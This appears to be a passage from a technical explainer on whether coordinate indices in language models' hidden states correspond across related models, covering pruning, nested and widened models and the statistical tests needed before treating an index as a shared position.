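Shared weights can also link models of different widths. *Width pruning* deletes coordinates and their weights from a trained model, then retrains what is left. If pruning deletes only coordinate 5, every later coordinate moves down by one, so coordinate 17 of the smaller model corresponds to coordinate 18 of the original.

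Right after pruning, each remaining coordinate corresponds exactly to one in the original model, but matching them requires the list of indices that were kept. Matching coordinates by number would work only up to the first deletion.

Retraining then changes the small model much as fine-tuning would, although it also has to compensate for the missing parts. *Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) says that pruning methods of this kind still need hundreds of billions of training tokens per compressed model. Sweeney's tests didn't include pruned models, so his retention figures may not apply to them.

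### Nested models

Nested training produces models of several sizes at once, with the small model forming part of the large one. Researchers also call it *Matryoshka* training, after the Russian dolls. If the small model uses the large model's first m coordinates, its coordinate 17 is also the large model's coordinate 17 as long as both use the same stored weights, even after further joint training.

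Nemotron Elastic, from NVIDIA, is a recent example. It contains models with 6 and 9 billion parameters inside one with 12 billion. The method has three steps:

1. Run text through the existing 12-billion-parameter model and add up the absolute value of each coordinate after normalisation.
2. Rank the coordinates by this total.
3. Train all three sizes together, letting the smaller ones drop coordinates from the bottom of the ranking.

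Taghibakhshi and colleagues rank MLP neurons and attention heads in a similar way, and a small trained network sets how much of each part to keep. The joint training used 110 billion tokens. All layers use the same residual coordinates, so these have to be chosen once for the whole model.

If the developers store a nested model's coordinates in ranked order, its coordinate 1 is whichever coordinate of the original model scored highest. Matching coordinates between the two models then requires the ranking.

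A shared coordinate can also hold different values in the two model sizes. Suppose the large model's hidden state is (3, 4, 1) and the small model keeps the first two coordinates. The RMS rises from 2.94 to 3.54, so normalisation turns the 3 into 1.02 in the large model but 0.85 in the small one. The small model may also skip layers and MLP neurons that would write to the coordinate.

Nested training imposes some order on the coordinates, because the first m have to work as a small model without the rest. Swapping coordinate 17 with coordinate 2,000, which is outside the first m, would damage the small model, but swapping it with another of the first m would not. Two nested families trained from different seeds would therefore both have the small model's coordinates in the first m positions, but coordinate 17 in one could correspond to any of the first m in the other.

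Designs called "nested" don't all nest the same part of the model. *Building a Nested LADDER for LLM Unstructured Post-Training Pruning* (2026) lists several, including MatFormer, Flextron and FlexRank. MatFormer mainly nests the neurons inside the MLPs, so its models can have the same residual width and share every residual coordinate. FlexRank instead extracts smaller models through low-rank approximations of the weight matrices.

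### Widened models

Developers also build large models from small ones by copying coordinates. *Hypercloning* doubles the width by storing the hidden state twice, so (3, 4) becomes (3, 4, 3, 4). As *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) sets out, each weight matrix W becomes

[[W/2 + η₁, W/2 − η₁], [W/2 + η₂, W/2 − η₂]]

where η₁ and η₂ contain small random numbers. Multiplying the first row of blocks by two copies of h gives (W/2 + η₁)h + (W/2 − η₁)h = Wh. The random numbers cancel, and the second row gives the same answer. For example, the row (1, 0) might become (0.6, −0.2, 0.4, 0.2), which still picks out the 3:

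0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3

Doubling leaves the average of the squared coordinates at 12.5, so RMSNorm needs no correction, unlike in the zero-padded example of the previous sections. Coordinate j of the small model has two exact counterparts in the large one, j and j + d.

*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) uses a more general rule that can copy some units more often than others and divides the weights that multiply them by the number of copies. When RMSNorm is applied to the hidden state, uneven copying no longer preserves the original model's computation exactly. Copying only the second coordinate turns (3, 4) into (3, 4, 4) and raises its RMS by 5%, but it turns (3, 0) into (3, 0, 0) and lowers its RMS by 18%. No fixed change to the weights could correct both, so the paper claims only to match the original model as closely as possible.

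The random numbers make the copies' weights slightly different, so the copies can develop separately once training resumes. If all their weights were identical, they would receive identical gradients and stay identical, wasting the extra width. The differences that make the new coordinates useful therefore also begin to separate them from their originals. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) notes that widening can fail unless developers balance preserving the old signal against breaking the symmetry between copies.

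Motif Technologies' *Motif 2 12.7B technical report* (2025) describes a model made this way. The developers widened Motif-2.6B to 4,096 coordinates by hypercloning, replaced its attention mechanism, added layers (which doesn't change the list of coordinates), and trained the result on 5.5 trillion tokens. Motif Technologies says hypercloning reproduces the small model's activations exactly, but this describes the model before that training. The report gives no measurement of whether, after training, a coordinate still resembles the Motif-2.6B coordinate it was copied from or the other copy of that coordinate.

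Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for pruned or widened models. The results for same-width descendants suggest that some of the correspondence would survive, but McCann's checkpoints suggest that long training can mix a lot of other content into each coordinate. Someone with both sets of weights could test this by running the same text through both models and checking whether each coordinate in the smaller model still matches one of its known copies in the larger one.

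### Shared embeddings

Models without a common ancestor can still share coordinates if their designers impose part of a common coordinate system, for example by giving them the same frozen embeddings. Every token then enters the residual stream with the same coordinates in every model.

In McCann's small models with shared embeddings and output weights, however, this did little to fix the numbering beyond the input.

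This is largely because the embeddings cover at most 15 of the 64 directions, as in the checkpoint comparison, and the layers can use the others in any arrangement. If two models agreed perfectly in those 15 directions and were unrelated in the rest, the trace of R would be about 15. The traces inside McCann's models ranged from about 7 to 20.

A language model with tens of thousands of tokens has embeddings that span many more directions, so sharing them between models might fix more of the coordinate numbering. McCann didn't test this because his Pythia models had separate embeddings. Even with shared embeddings, the models' layers could write new content to the same directions in different ways.

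### Networks without interchangeable coordinates

A designer can also remove the symmetry that makes coordinates interchangeable by freezing some weights in every reading matrix during training, with a different pattern of frozen values for each coordinate. Coordinates 17 and 203 can't be swapped in such a model, because that would require swapping their frozen weights too. The exchangeability argument no longer applies, because the two coordinates start out different in every run.

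Freezing the same weights in two models makes it possible for their coordinates to match by index, but doesn't guarantee it. If the frozen weights are few or small, training can work around them, and models trained from different seeds may still assign the same content to different coordinates. Fixed position codes have a similar effect by accident, but they don't determine which coordinates hold content other than position.

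### Concepts tied to chosen coordinates

Instead of fixing the weights, a designer can add a penalty to the training loss that ties a concept to a coordinate. To put "red" at coordinate 1, the penalty needs two parts:

1. On text labelled as being about red, it falls as the hidden state h points more nearly along the first axis. One choice is 1 − cos(h, e₁), where e₁ = (1, 0, ..., 0).
2. On all text, it rises with the size of coordinate 1, which discourages other concepts from using it.

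Without the second part, other concepts can drift towards the same axis. But the second part works against the first on red text, so the designer has to balance their strengths. In a toy transformer with 64 coordinates that learned to mix colours, a penalty of this kind placed red along the chosen axis with almost no loss of accuracy.

Two models trained with the same penalty would share coordinate 1 by design, even if their widths differed. The other coordinates would remain arbitrary. The method also needs labels for each concept, and it shows that the concept is present at the coordinate, not that the model relies on it there. (A distillation loss that makes a student copy its teacher's hidden state entry by entry would fix all of the coordinates at once, but only at the layers where it applies.)

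### Comparison of the routes

| Route | What the models share | Can widths differ? | What can erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or continued pretraining | every index | no | rotating or relabelling one model; long training that changes the content |
| Checkpoints of one run | every index, with content that drifts | no | large changes in content, especially early in training |
| Width pruning | the coordinates that were kept, under new numbers | yes | losing the list of kept indices; heavy retraining |
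| Nested training | the first m coordinates | yes | storing a model in a different order; training an extracted model separately |
| Widening by copying | each small coordinate and its copies | yes | long training that separates the copies |
| Shared frozen embeddings | the directions that the embeddings use | no | new content written by the layers |
| Frozen differences between coordinates | a possible common order | only if the design covers both widths | frozen weights too weak to guide training |
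| Penalties for chosen concepts | the chosen coordinates only | yes | later training without the penalty |

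## What evidence would justify treating an index as a shared position?

A model's documentation may not describe how its makers produced it, and even if the model has a known ancestor, coordinate 17 may no longer have the same function. Anyone who wants to look up a coordinate in a second model therefore has to test whether it corresponds to the one in the first. Each of the five tests below has a *null hypothesis*, the uninteresting explanation that the evidence must rule out. The first test determines how much evidence the others must supply.

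### Name a route

*Null hypothesis: the two models started from independent random weights, so no index could have carried over.*

Under the null hypothesis, the prior probability that two coordinates share an index is only 1/d. But agreement is the default assumption when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

A model card or technical report often settles the question. Where none exists, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, show how to test for a common origin using only the weights:

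1. Measure how similar the weights of models A and B are, with everything in its stored order.
2. Relabel A's units at random, moving their weights with them, and measure the similarity again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say 999, and see where the original similarity ranks.

If the models are independent, A's stored order is no more likely than any other order to match B best, so the original similarity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Because the test relies on the exchangeability argument, it assumes that A's training treated all units alike, but it requires no assumptions about how B was made, which is useful when B comes from an unknown source. Zhu and colleagues mainly relabel MLP neurons, but their proof covers any finite set of relabellings that training treats alike, including relabellings of residual coordinates.

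"Independence Tests for Language Models" tested 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from Llama 2's weights. The paper counts a model trained on another model's outputs as independent, which is right for this purpose because training on a model's text doesn't copy its coordinates.

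A negative result is less informative, because someone could fine-tune a model and then shuffle its units, and the test would miss the relationship. A second test by the same researchers handles this case by matching the units first. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B became the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models, but unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact probabilities.

A reliable record of how coordinates correspond is better than any search for matches. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates in copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned the copies for 1,500 steps and then tried to recover the known correspondence. Matching the finished models' activations directly recovered only 60.3% of the coordinates on average, whereas keeping the original list of labels recovered all of them. Matching each saved checkpoint to the next and chaining the results raised the figure to 91.1%. With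 Llama-3.2-1B, however, chaining did slightly worse than direct matching (66.9% against 70.3%), because an error at one step carries through the rest of the chain. In the worst run, two faulty steps each misplaced more than 1,900 of the 2,048 coordinates.

### Match coordinates on the same text

*Null hypothesis: the coordinate has no real partner in the other model, and the best match is a product of the search.*

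Run the same text through both models and correlate every coordinate of A with every coordinate of B. The *assignment step* then chooses one entry from each row and each column of the resulting table so that the total is as large as possible. This pairs the coordinates one to one. Here is an invented example with three coordinates:

| | B's 1 | B's 2 | B's 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
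| A's 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| A's 3 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The true pairs are A's 1 with B's 2, A's 2 with B's 3, and A's 3 with B's 1, and the last two pairs are negatively correlated. The three correlations add up to 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.8. The assignment step gets a higher total, 0.9 + 0.0 + 0.1 = 1.0, by keeping the first pair and swapping the partners of the other two, so only one of its three matches is correct. With absolute values, the true pairs total 2.6, more than any alternative, and the original table then shows which signs to reverse.

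Sweeney proves that more text doesn't fix this problem. Suppose B is a relabelled copy of A, and A's coordinates are uncorrelated with each other. As the amount of text grows, matching on raw correlations finds the coordinates whose signs were not flipped and misses all the others. (If only one coordinate was flipped, matching still finds it, because there is no other flipped coordinate for it to swap partners with.) If the signs are random, matching misses about half of the coordinates. This agrees with his tests on relabelled RMSNorm models, where raw correlations recovered 49.4% to 49.9% of coordinates and absolute correlations recovered 100%.

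For models that are not copies, the matches also need checking on new text, separate from the text used to find them. In their brain comparisons, de Varda and colleagues kept all the sentences of a passage on the same side of the split, because neighbouring sentences share content. It also helps to remove anything that makes all coordinates rise and fall together. When comparing separate pretraining runs, Sweeney dropped the first two tokens of each sequence and subtracted the part of each coordinate that was predictable from the overall size of the hidden state.

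A useful control is to shuffle the token order of one model's hidden states, so that they no longer line up with the other model's, and then repeat the search. When Sweeney did this, 49.7% of the resulting matches had negative signs. Meaningless matches can therefore have reversed signs about half the time, so finding that proportion is not evidence of a real relabelling.

The search also needs far more text for natural pairs than for exact copies. Sweeney matched Qwen2.5-1.5B to its Math version using increasing amounts of text, and compared each result with the one from 36,010 tokens:

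| Tokens used | Same partner as with 36,010 tokens |
|---|---|
| 39 | 5.7% |
| 270 | 15.7% |
| 1,830 | 73.2% |
| 6,619 | 82.9% |
| 27,044 | 93.6% |

This measures how stable the matches are, not whether they are correct. But it shows how a small sample could make closely related models look unrelated. Too little text may also partly explain the poor recovery in the fine-tuning experiment, since Sweeney's default sample has only about 500 tokens. For one pair of runs from a 200-step version of that experiment, direct matching recovered 28% of the coordinates with 39 tokens and 99% with 7,873.

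### Count the matches that fall on the same index

*Null hypothesis: the numbering of B is random relative to A.*

To support index agreement, coordinates in model A have to match coordinates with the same index in model B more often than expected by chance. A validated match between A's coordinate 17 and B's coordinate 203 does not support it. For models of equal width, chance produces one same-index match on average. If A has m coordinates and B has a larger number n, each of A's coordinates has a 1/n chance of matching the same index in B, so the expected number of same-index matches is m/n. For widths of 1,536 and 2,304, that is two-thirds of a match.

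The number of matches closely follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, nearly independent events occur. With an expected value of 1, the probability of exactly k matches is about e⁻¹/k!, so

P(5 or more) ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.004

| Same-index matches | Equal widths | Widths 1,536 and 2,304 |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 | 63% | 49% |
| at least 2 | 26% | 14% |
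| at least 3 | 8% | 3% |
| at least 4 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| at least 5 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

Chance can therefore explain the roughly three coordinates that kept their index between Qwen2-1.5B and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model, but not the roughly 1,376 that kept it between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the distilled model.

The count is more sensitive if it includes only positive matches. Inherited coordinates keep their signs as well as their indices, so this restriction halves the number of matches expected by chance without excluding inherited ones. It also helps to count only pairs that stayed the same on several kinds of text. If 28 of 896 coordinates pass that filter, the number of same-index matches expected by chance is only 28/896 ≈ 0.03, so even one would be worth investigating.

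Zhu and colleagues instead match the units and calculate the rank correlation between the units' indices in A and their partners' indices in B. If the models are independent, the matching is equivalent to drawing a random order, so the correlation's probability can be calculated exactly. It makes sense to calculate both this correlation and the number of coordinates that keep their index, because the two can disagree. Moving one coordinate from position 5 to the end of a list of 4,096 shifts every later coordinate by one, so only four keep their index, but the rank correlation is still 0.999. If 20 coordinates keep their index and the rest are scrambled, the rank correlation is only about 0.005, well within its chance variation of 0.016, even though a count of 20 would almost never happen by chance.

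Software can also create same-index matches. If several coordinates never vary, their correlations are undefined, and a program that replaces them with zeros may pair those coordinates in numerical order. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

### Coincidences among outliers

A single shared index can look more convincing than a count, especially if it belongs to an outlier coordinate. Suppose two unrelated models of width 4,096 have five outliers each. There are 25 ways to pair an outlier from one with an outlier from the other, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing an index. The probability of at least one shared index is therefore about

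25 / 4,096 ≈ 0.6%

For two models chosen in advance, this would be fairly strong evidence against coincidence. But if someone collects the outliers of 20 unrelated models, there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs to compare. About 190 × 0.006 ≈ 1.2 of those pairs would be expected to share an index by coincidence, and the chance of finding at least one is almost 70%. If a post shows only the matching pair, readers can't see the other 189 comparisons, which make the match unsurprising.

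The simplest correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.026% here. One shared outlier doesn't meet that threshold. Two shared outliers in the same pair of models would, because the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 84,000. An undocumented common ancestor would then be the first explanation to check.

### Push the coordinate in both models

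*Null hypothesis: changing coordinate 17 in B affects its output no more like changing coordinate 17 in A than changing any other coordinate would.*

Two coordinates can be active on the same tokens without having the same effect on what the models predict. A researcher can compare their effects by shifting the coordinate in each model on the same text and correlating the resulting changes in the logits, as Sweeney did for his stable pairs. Each shift should be a multiple of that coordinate's standard deviation, because the models may use very different scales. The models also need to share a vocabulary, or at least enough tokens to compare.

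The result means little without the same test on other coordinates of B. If the index made no difference, coordinate 17 would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a higher correlation than all 999 randomly chosen coordinates. A second control tests random directions of the same length. If they correlate just as well, the effect doesn't depend on the axis.

Sweeney's correlations for pairs with opposite signs, here with more models and a smaller push as well, show why the controls matter:

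| Models | Size of push (standard deviations) | Corresponding directions | Second push reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 0.132 | −0.112 |
| Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 0.185 | −0.010 |
| two versions of TinyLlama | 2 | 0.118 | −0.106 |
| two versions of TinyLlama | 8 | 0.169 | −0.051 |
| Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 0.189 | −0.021 |

Reversing the direction of a small push nearly reverses the correlation, as expected if the coordinate has a specific effect, but reversing a large push only reduces the correlation to about zero. A large push probably has some effects that are the same in either direction, such as general damage to the model's predictions, and this damage may be similar in two models for reasons unrelated to the coordinate. Mismatched pairs in the last comparison still had a correlation of 0.055. Testing several sizes of push is therefore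 worthwhile.

A fitted rotation is a harder control to beat because it turns one coordinate of A into a direction that mixes all the coordinates of B. In the smaller Qwen pair, pushing along such directions gave a correlation of 0.209, compared with 0.185 for the single matched coordinate, so the single coordinate isn't the best counterpart. But when Sweeney fitted a rotation at one layer and kept only the largest entry of each direction, that entry gave the same partner and sign for all ten pairs, so the two methods agree on which coordinate is closest.

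Researchers should measure the effects by running the modified model rather than estimating them from the slope of the loss, as the faster method of *attribution patching* does. McCann compared attribution patching's estimates with measured effects in five small bracket-reading models, and the correlation ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. In one Pythia-70m model it was 0.05. He attributes this to the slope being close to zero and mostly noise at the end of training.

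McCann also set his pass criteria before the analysis. One required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of removing components, and comparisons between seeds clearly failed it. To test a claim about one coordinate, a researcher would likewise record the index, the size of the change to apply and the required result before examining the second model.

### Relabel one model deliberately

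*Null hypothesis: the reported index comes from something other than the model's coordinates, such as the order in which the software stores its results.*

A researcher can test the method by randomly relabeling model B's residual coordinates (with sign flips if it uses RMSNorm), checking that its logits are unchanged apart from rounding, and running the whole analysis again. If the original results included coordinate 17, and coordinate 17 has moved to position 203, the new results should include 203. Translating the new results back to the original labels should restore the original list.

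Sweeney applied this audit to a published method for finding the direction that makes Llama-2-7B-chat refuse requests. The relabelled model's logits differed from the original's by at most 0.00003, and once he translated the indices, the direction's ten largest coordinates were the same ten as before. He also shuffled BERT's MLP neurons to audit a method that locates facts in individual neurons.

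When a claim compares two models, A and B, the audit can also test the matching software. Shuffling B's coordinate labels should reduce the number of same-index matches to about one, whatever it was before. If 40 remain, the software is producing them. The search for matches should also recover the shuffle from the activations of B and its relabelled copy. If it can't, its failure to match A with B isn't informative.

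Passing the audit shows that an index belongs to a particular file, so a report about coordinate 17 should name the exact release and ideally state whether the numbering starts at zero or one. Passing doesn't show that two models share an index, because any sound method passes.

### An invented claim: "dimension 512 encodes negation in both models"

Suppose a researcher compares two language models, A and B, whose hidden states each have 4,096 coordinates. She gives both models sentences with and without "not", such as "the door is not open" and "the door is now open", and finds that the value of coordinate 512 differs significantly between the two groups in both models, at the 5% level.

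If no coordinate had anything to do with negation, about 205 of the 4,096 would still pass that threshold in each model, and about ten (5% of 5% of 4,096) would pass in both by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recalls a famous example of such false positives. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons found regions that seemed to predict emotions. The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights, finding components of the hidden states that appear to correlate with sentiment in 300 sentences from film reviews.

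Suppose coordinate 512 also passes a threshold of 0.05/4,096 in both models. This rules out pure noise, but the shared index could still be a coincidence. Trained models may spread information about negation over many coordinates, and if 1,000 coordinates pass in each model, about 244 will pass in both by chance. *The Dead Salmons* also warns that some results remain well above chance in an untrained network, so the researcher should repeat the analysis on A and B with random weights. A model could also pass her test by keeping the words "not" and "now" apart, without representing negation. Sentences with "never" or "nobody" would help to check for this.

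Rank is a better measure. Suppose coordinate 512 is the one most strongly related to negation in model A, and she chose it before looking at model B. The probability that it is in B's top ten by chance is 10/4,096, or about 0.2%. But if she compared the two models' top-ten lists for 40 concepts and then wrote about the one with an overlap, she should have expected about one overlap by chance.

The conclusions she can draw from the five tests depend on how the models were made. Suppose B is a fine-tuned version of A, so it could have inherited A's coordinate order. Suppose also that on new text, A's coordinate 512 pairs with B's 512 with a positive sign, and nearly all the other coordinates keep their index too. Pushing 512 in both models has more similar effects than pushing 512 in A and any of 999 other coordinates in B. When she relabels B's coordinates, the match moves to the new position.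 She can then say that coordinate 512 is the same position in both models. To claim that it encodes negation, she must also show that pushing it changes how the models handle negated sentences more than it changes other predictions.

Now suppose that different companies trained A and B from scratch, so there is no known reason for their indices to correspond. The search pairs A's 512 with B's 3,071, and their correlation on new text is −0.3. Only one coordinate in the whole model is paired with its own index. Pushing B's 512 has no effect similar to pushing A's. The original claim fails, but a weaker claim may survive, that A's 512 behaves somewhat like B's 3,071 with its sign reversed. Both models may also carry information about negation at coordinate 512 by coincidence.

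### What each kind of evidence supports

The table uses coordinate 17 in model A and either 17 or 203 in model B. Each result is assumed to have passed its controls.

| Evidence | What one can say |
|---|---|
| Coordinate 17 predicts a property on new text, better than in an untrained network | "The property is readable from coordinate 17 in model A." |
| Pushing coordinate 17 also changes the relevant outputs more than pushing other coordinates | "Model A's outputs depend on coordinate 17 in this way." |
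| Native axes match across the models better than rotated ones | "Some axes in A and B are more alike than random axes." |
| A's 17 and B's 203 correlate on new text, with the same sign each time | "A's 17 and B's 203 are matched coordinates." |
| Pushing A's 17 and B's 203 also has similar effects | "The matched coordinates play similar roles." |
| The same index stands out in A and B, with no known route | "The index coincides." |
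| One model descends from the other, and nobody has relabelled either | "The two models started with the same numbering." |
| Far more coordinates match their own index than chance predicts | "The two models largely share a numbering." |
| There is a known route, A's 17 matches B's 17 on new text, and pushing both has similar effects | "Coordinate 17 is the same position in both models." |
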